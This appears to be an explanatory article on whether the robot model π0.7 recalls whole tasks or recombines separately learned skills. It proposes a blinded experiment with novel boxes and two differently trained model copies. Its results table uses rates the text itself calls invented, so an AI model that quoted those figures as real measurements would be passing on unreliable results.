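Ai and colleagues admit that with so much data they can't say for certain which tasks are new, and that π0.7 may mainly be "remixing" skills from elsewhere. They argue that remixing is the essence of this kind of generalisation and that the practical effect is similar. They are right that remixing is a real ability, since a person using an air fryer for the first time doesn't invent any new movements either.

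The difference still matters for predicting failures. A robot that relies on recall will do well only on tasks close to its training data, while one that can recombine its skills should cope with many new combinations of them. Someone deciding whether to leave π0.7 alone in a kitchen would want to know where it "will succeed or fail", but Shi told TechCrunch that this is very hard to know.

An experimenter could separate the two by building new boxes, so that no web page or earlier recording shows how to use them. Each box would open in its own way, perhaps by sliding a panel or twisting a knob, and hold an object in its own way, perhaps on a hook or in a slot. The robot would have to open the box and put the object in.

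Two copies of one model are trained on 20 such boxes. Copy A is trained on recordings of the whole task for boxes 1 to 10, but on separate recordings of opening and inserting for boxes 11 to 20. Copy B is trained on the reverse. Each box then tests recall in one copy and recombination in the other, so differences in difficulty between the boxes cancel out. Ten more boxes open in a way that neither copy was trained on.

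In the test, the robot receives two short clips, one of opening the box and one of inserting the object. In the wrong-example control, the second clip shows another action the robot could do with the same object, such as standing it on the lid. In other runs, the robot receives no clips. The person recording what the robot does doesn't know which copy or clips are in use. The table gives invented rates at which the robot puts the object in the box, with 200 runs for each figure.

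| Training data | Right clips | Wrong clips | No clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task | 78% | 12% | 30% |
| Both parts, separately | 62% | 6% | 9% |
| Inserting only | 14% | 3% | 4% |

When the robot is given the right clips, having seen the whole task in training adds 16 percentage points, which is the benefit of recall. A robot that could only recall would do about as badly when training covered the parts separately as when it left one out. The gap between 62% with separate parts and 14% with a missing part is therefore evidence of recombination. The 14% also fits Generalist's idea that the clips remind the robot of what it has learned, because they help little when it has never practised one of the movements. If the result with a missing part were close to 62%, the clips would be teaching the robot something new.

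Runs with the same box are likely to be similar, so the experimenter should also compare the results box by box. If the right clips beat the wrong ones for 15 of the 20 boxes, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, only about 4% of the time.

The experimenter also has to count how often the wrong clips lead the robot to stand the object on the lid, because the low figures alone could mean that those clips merely disrupted its behaviour.
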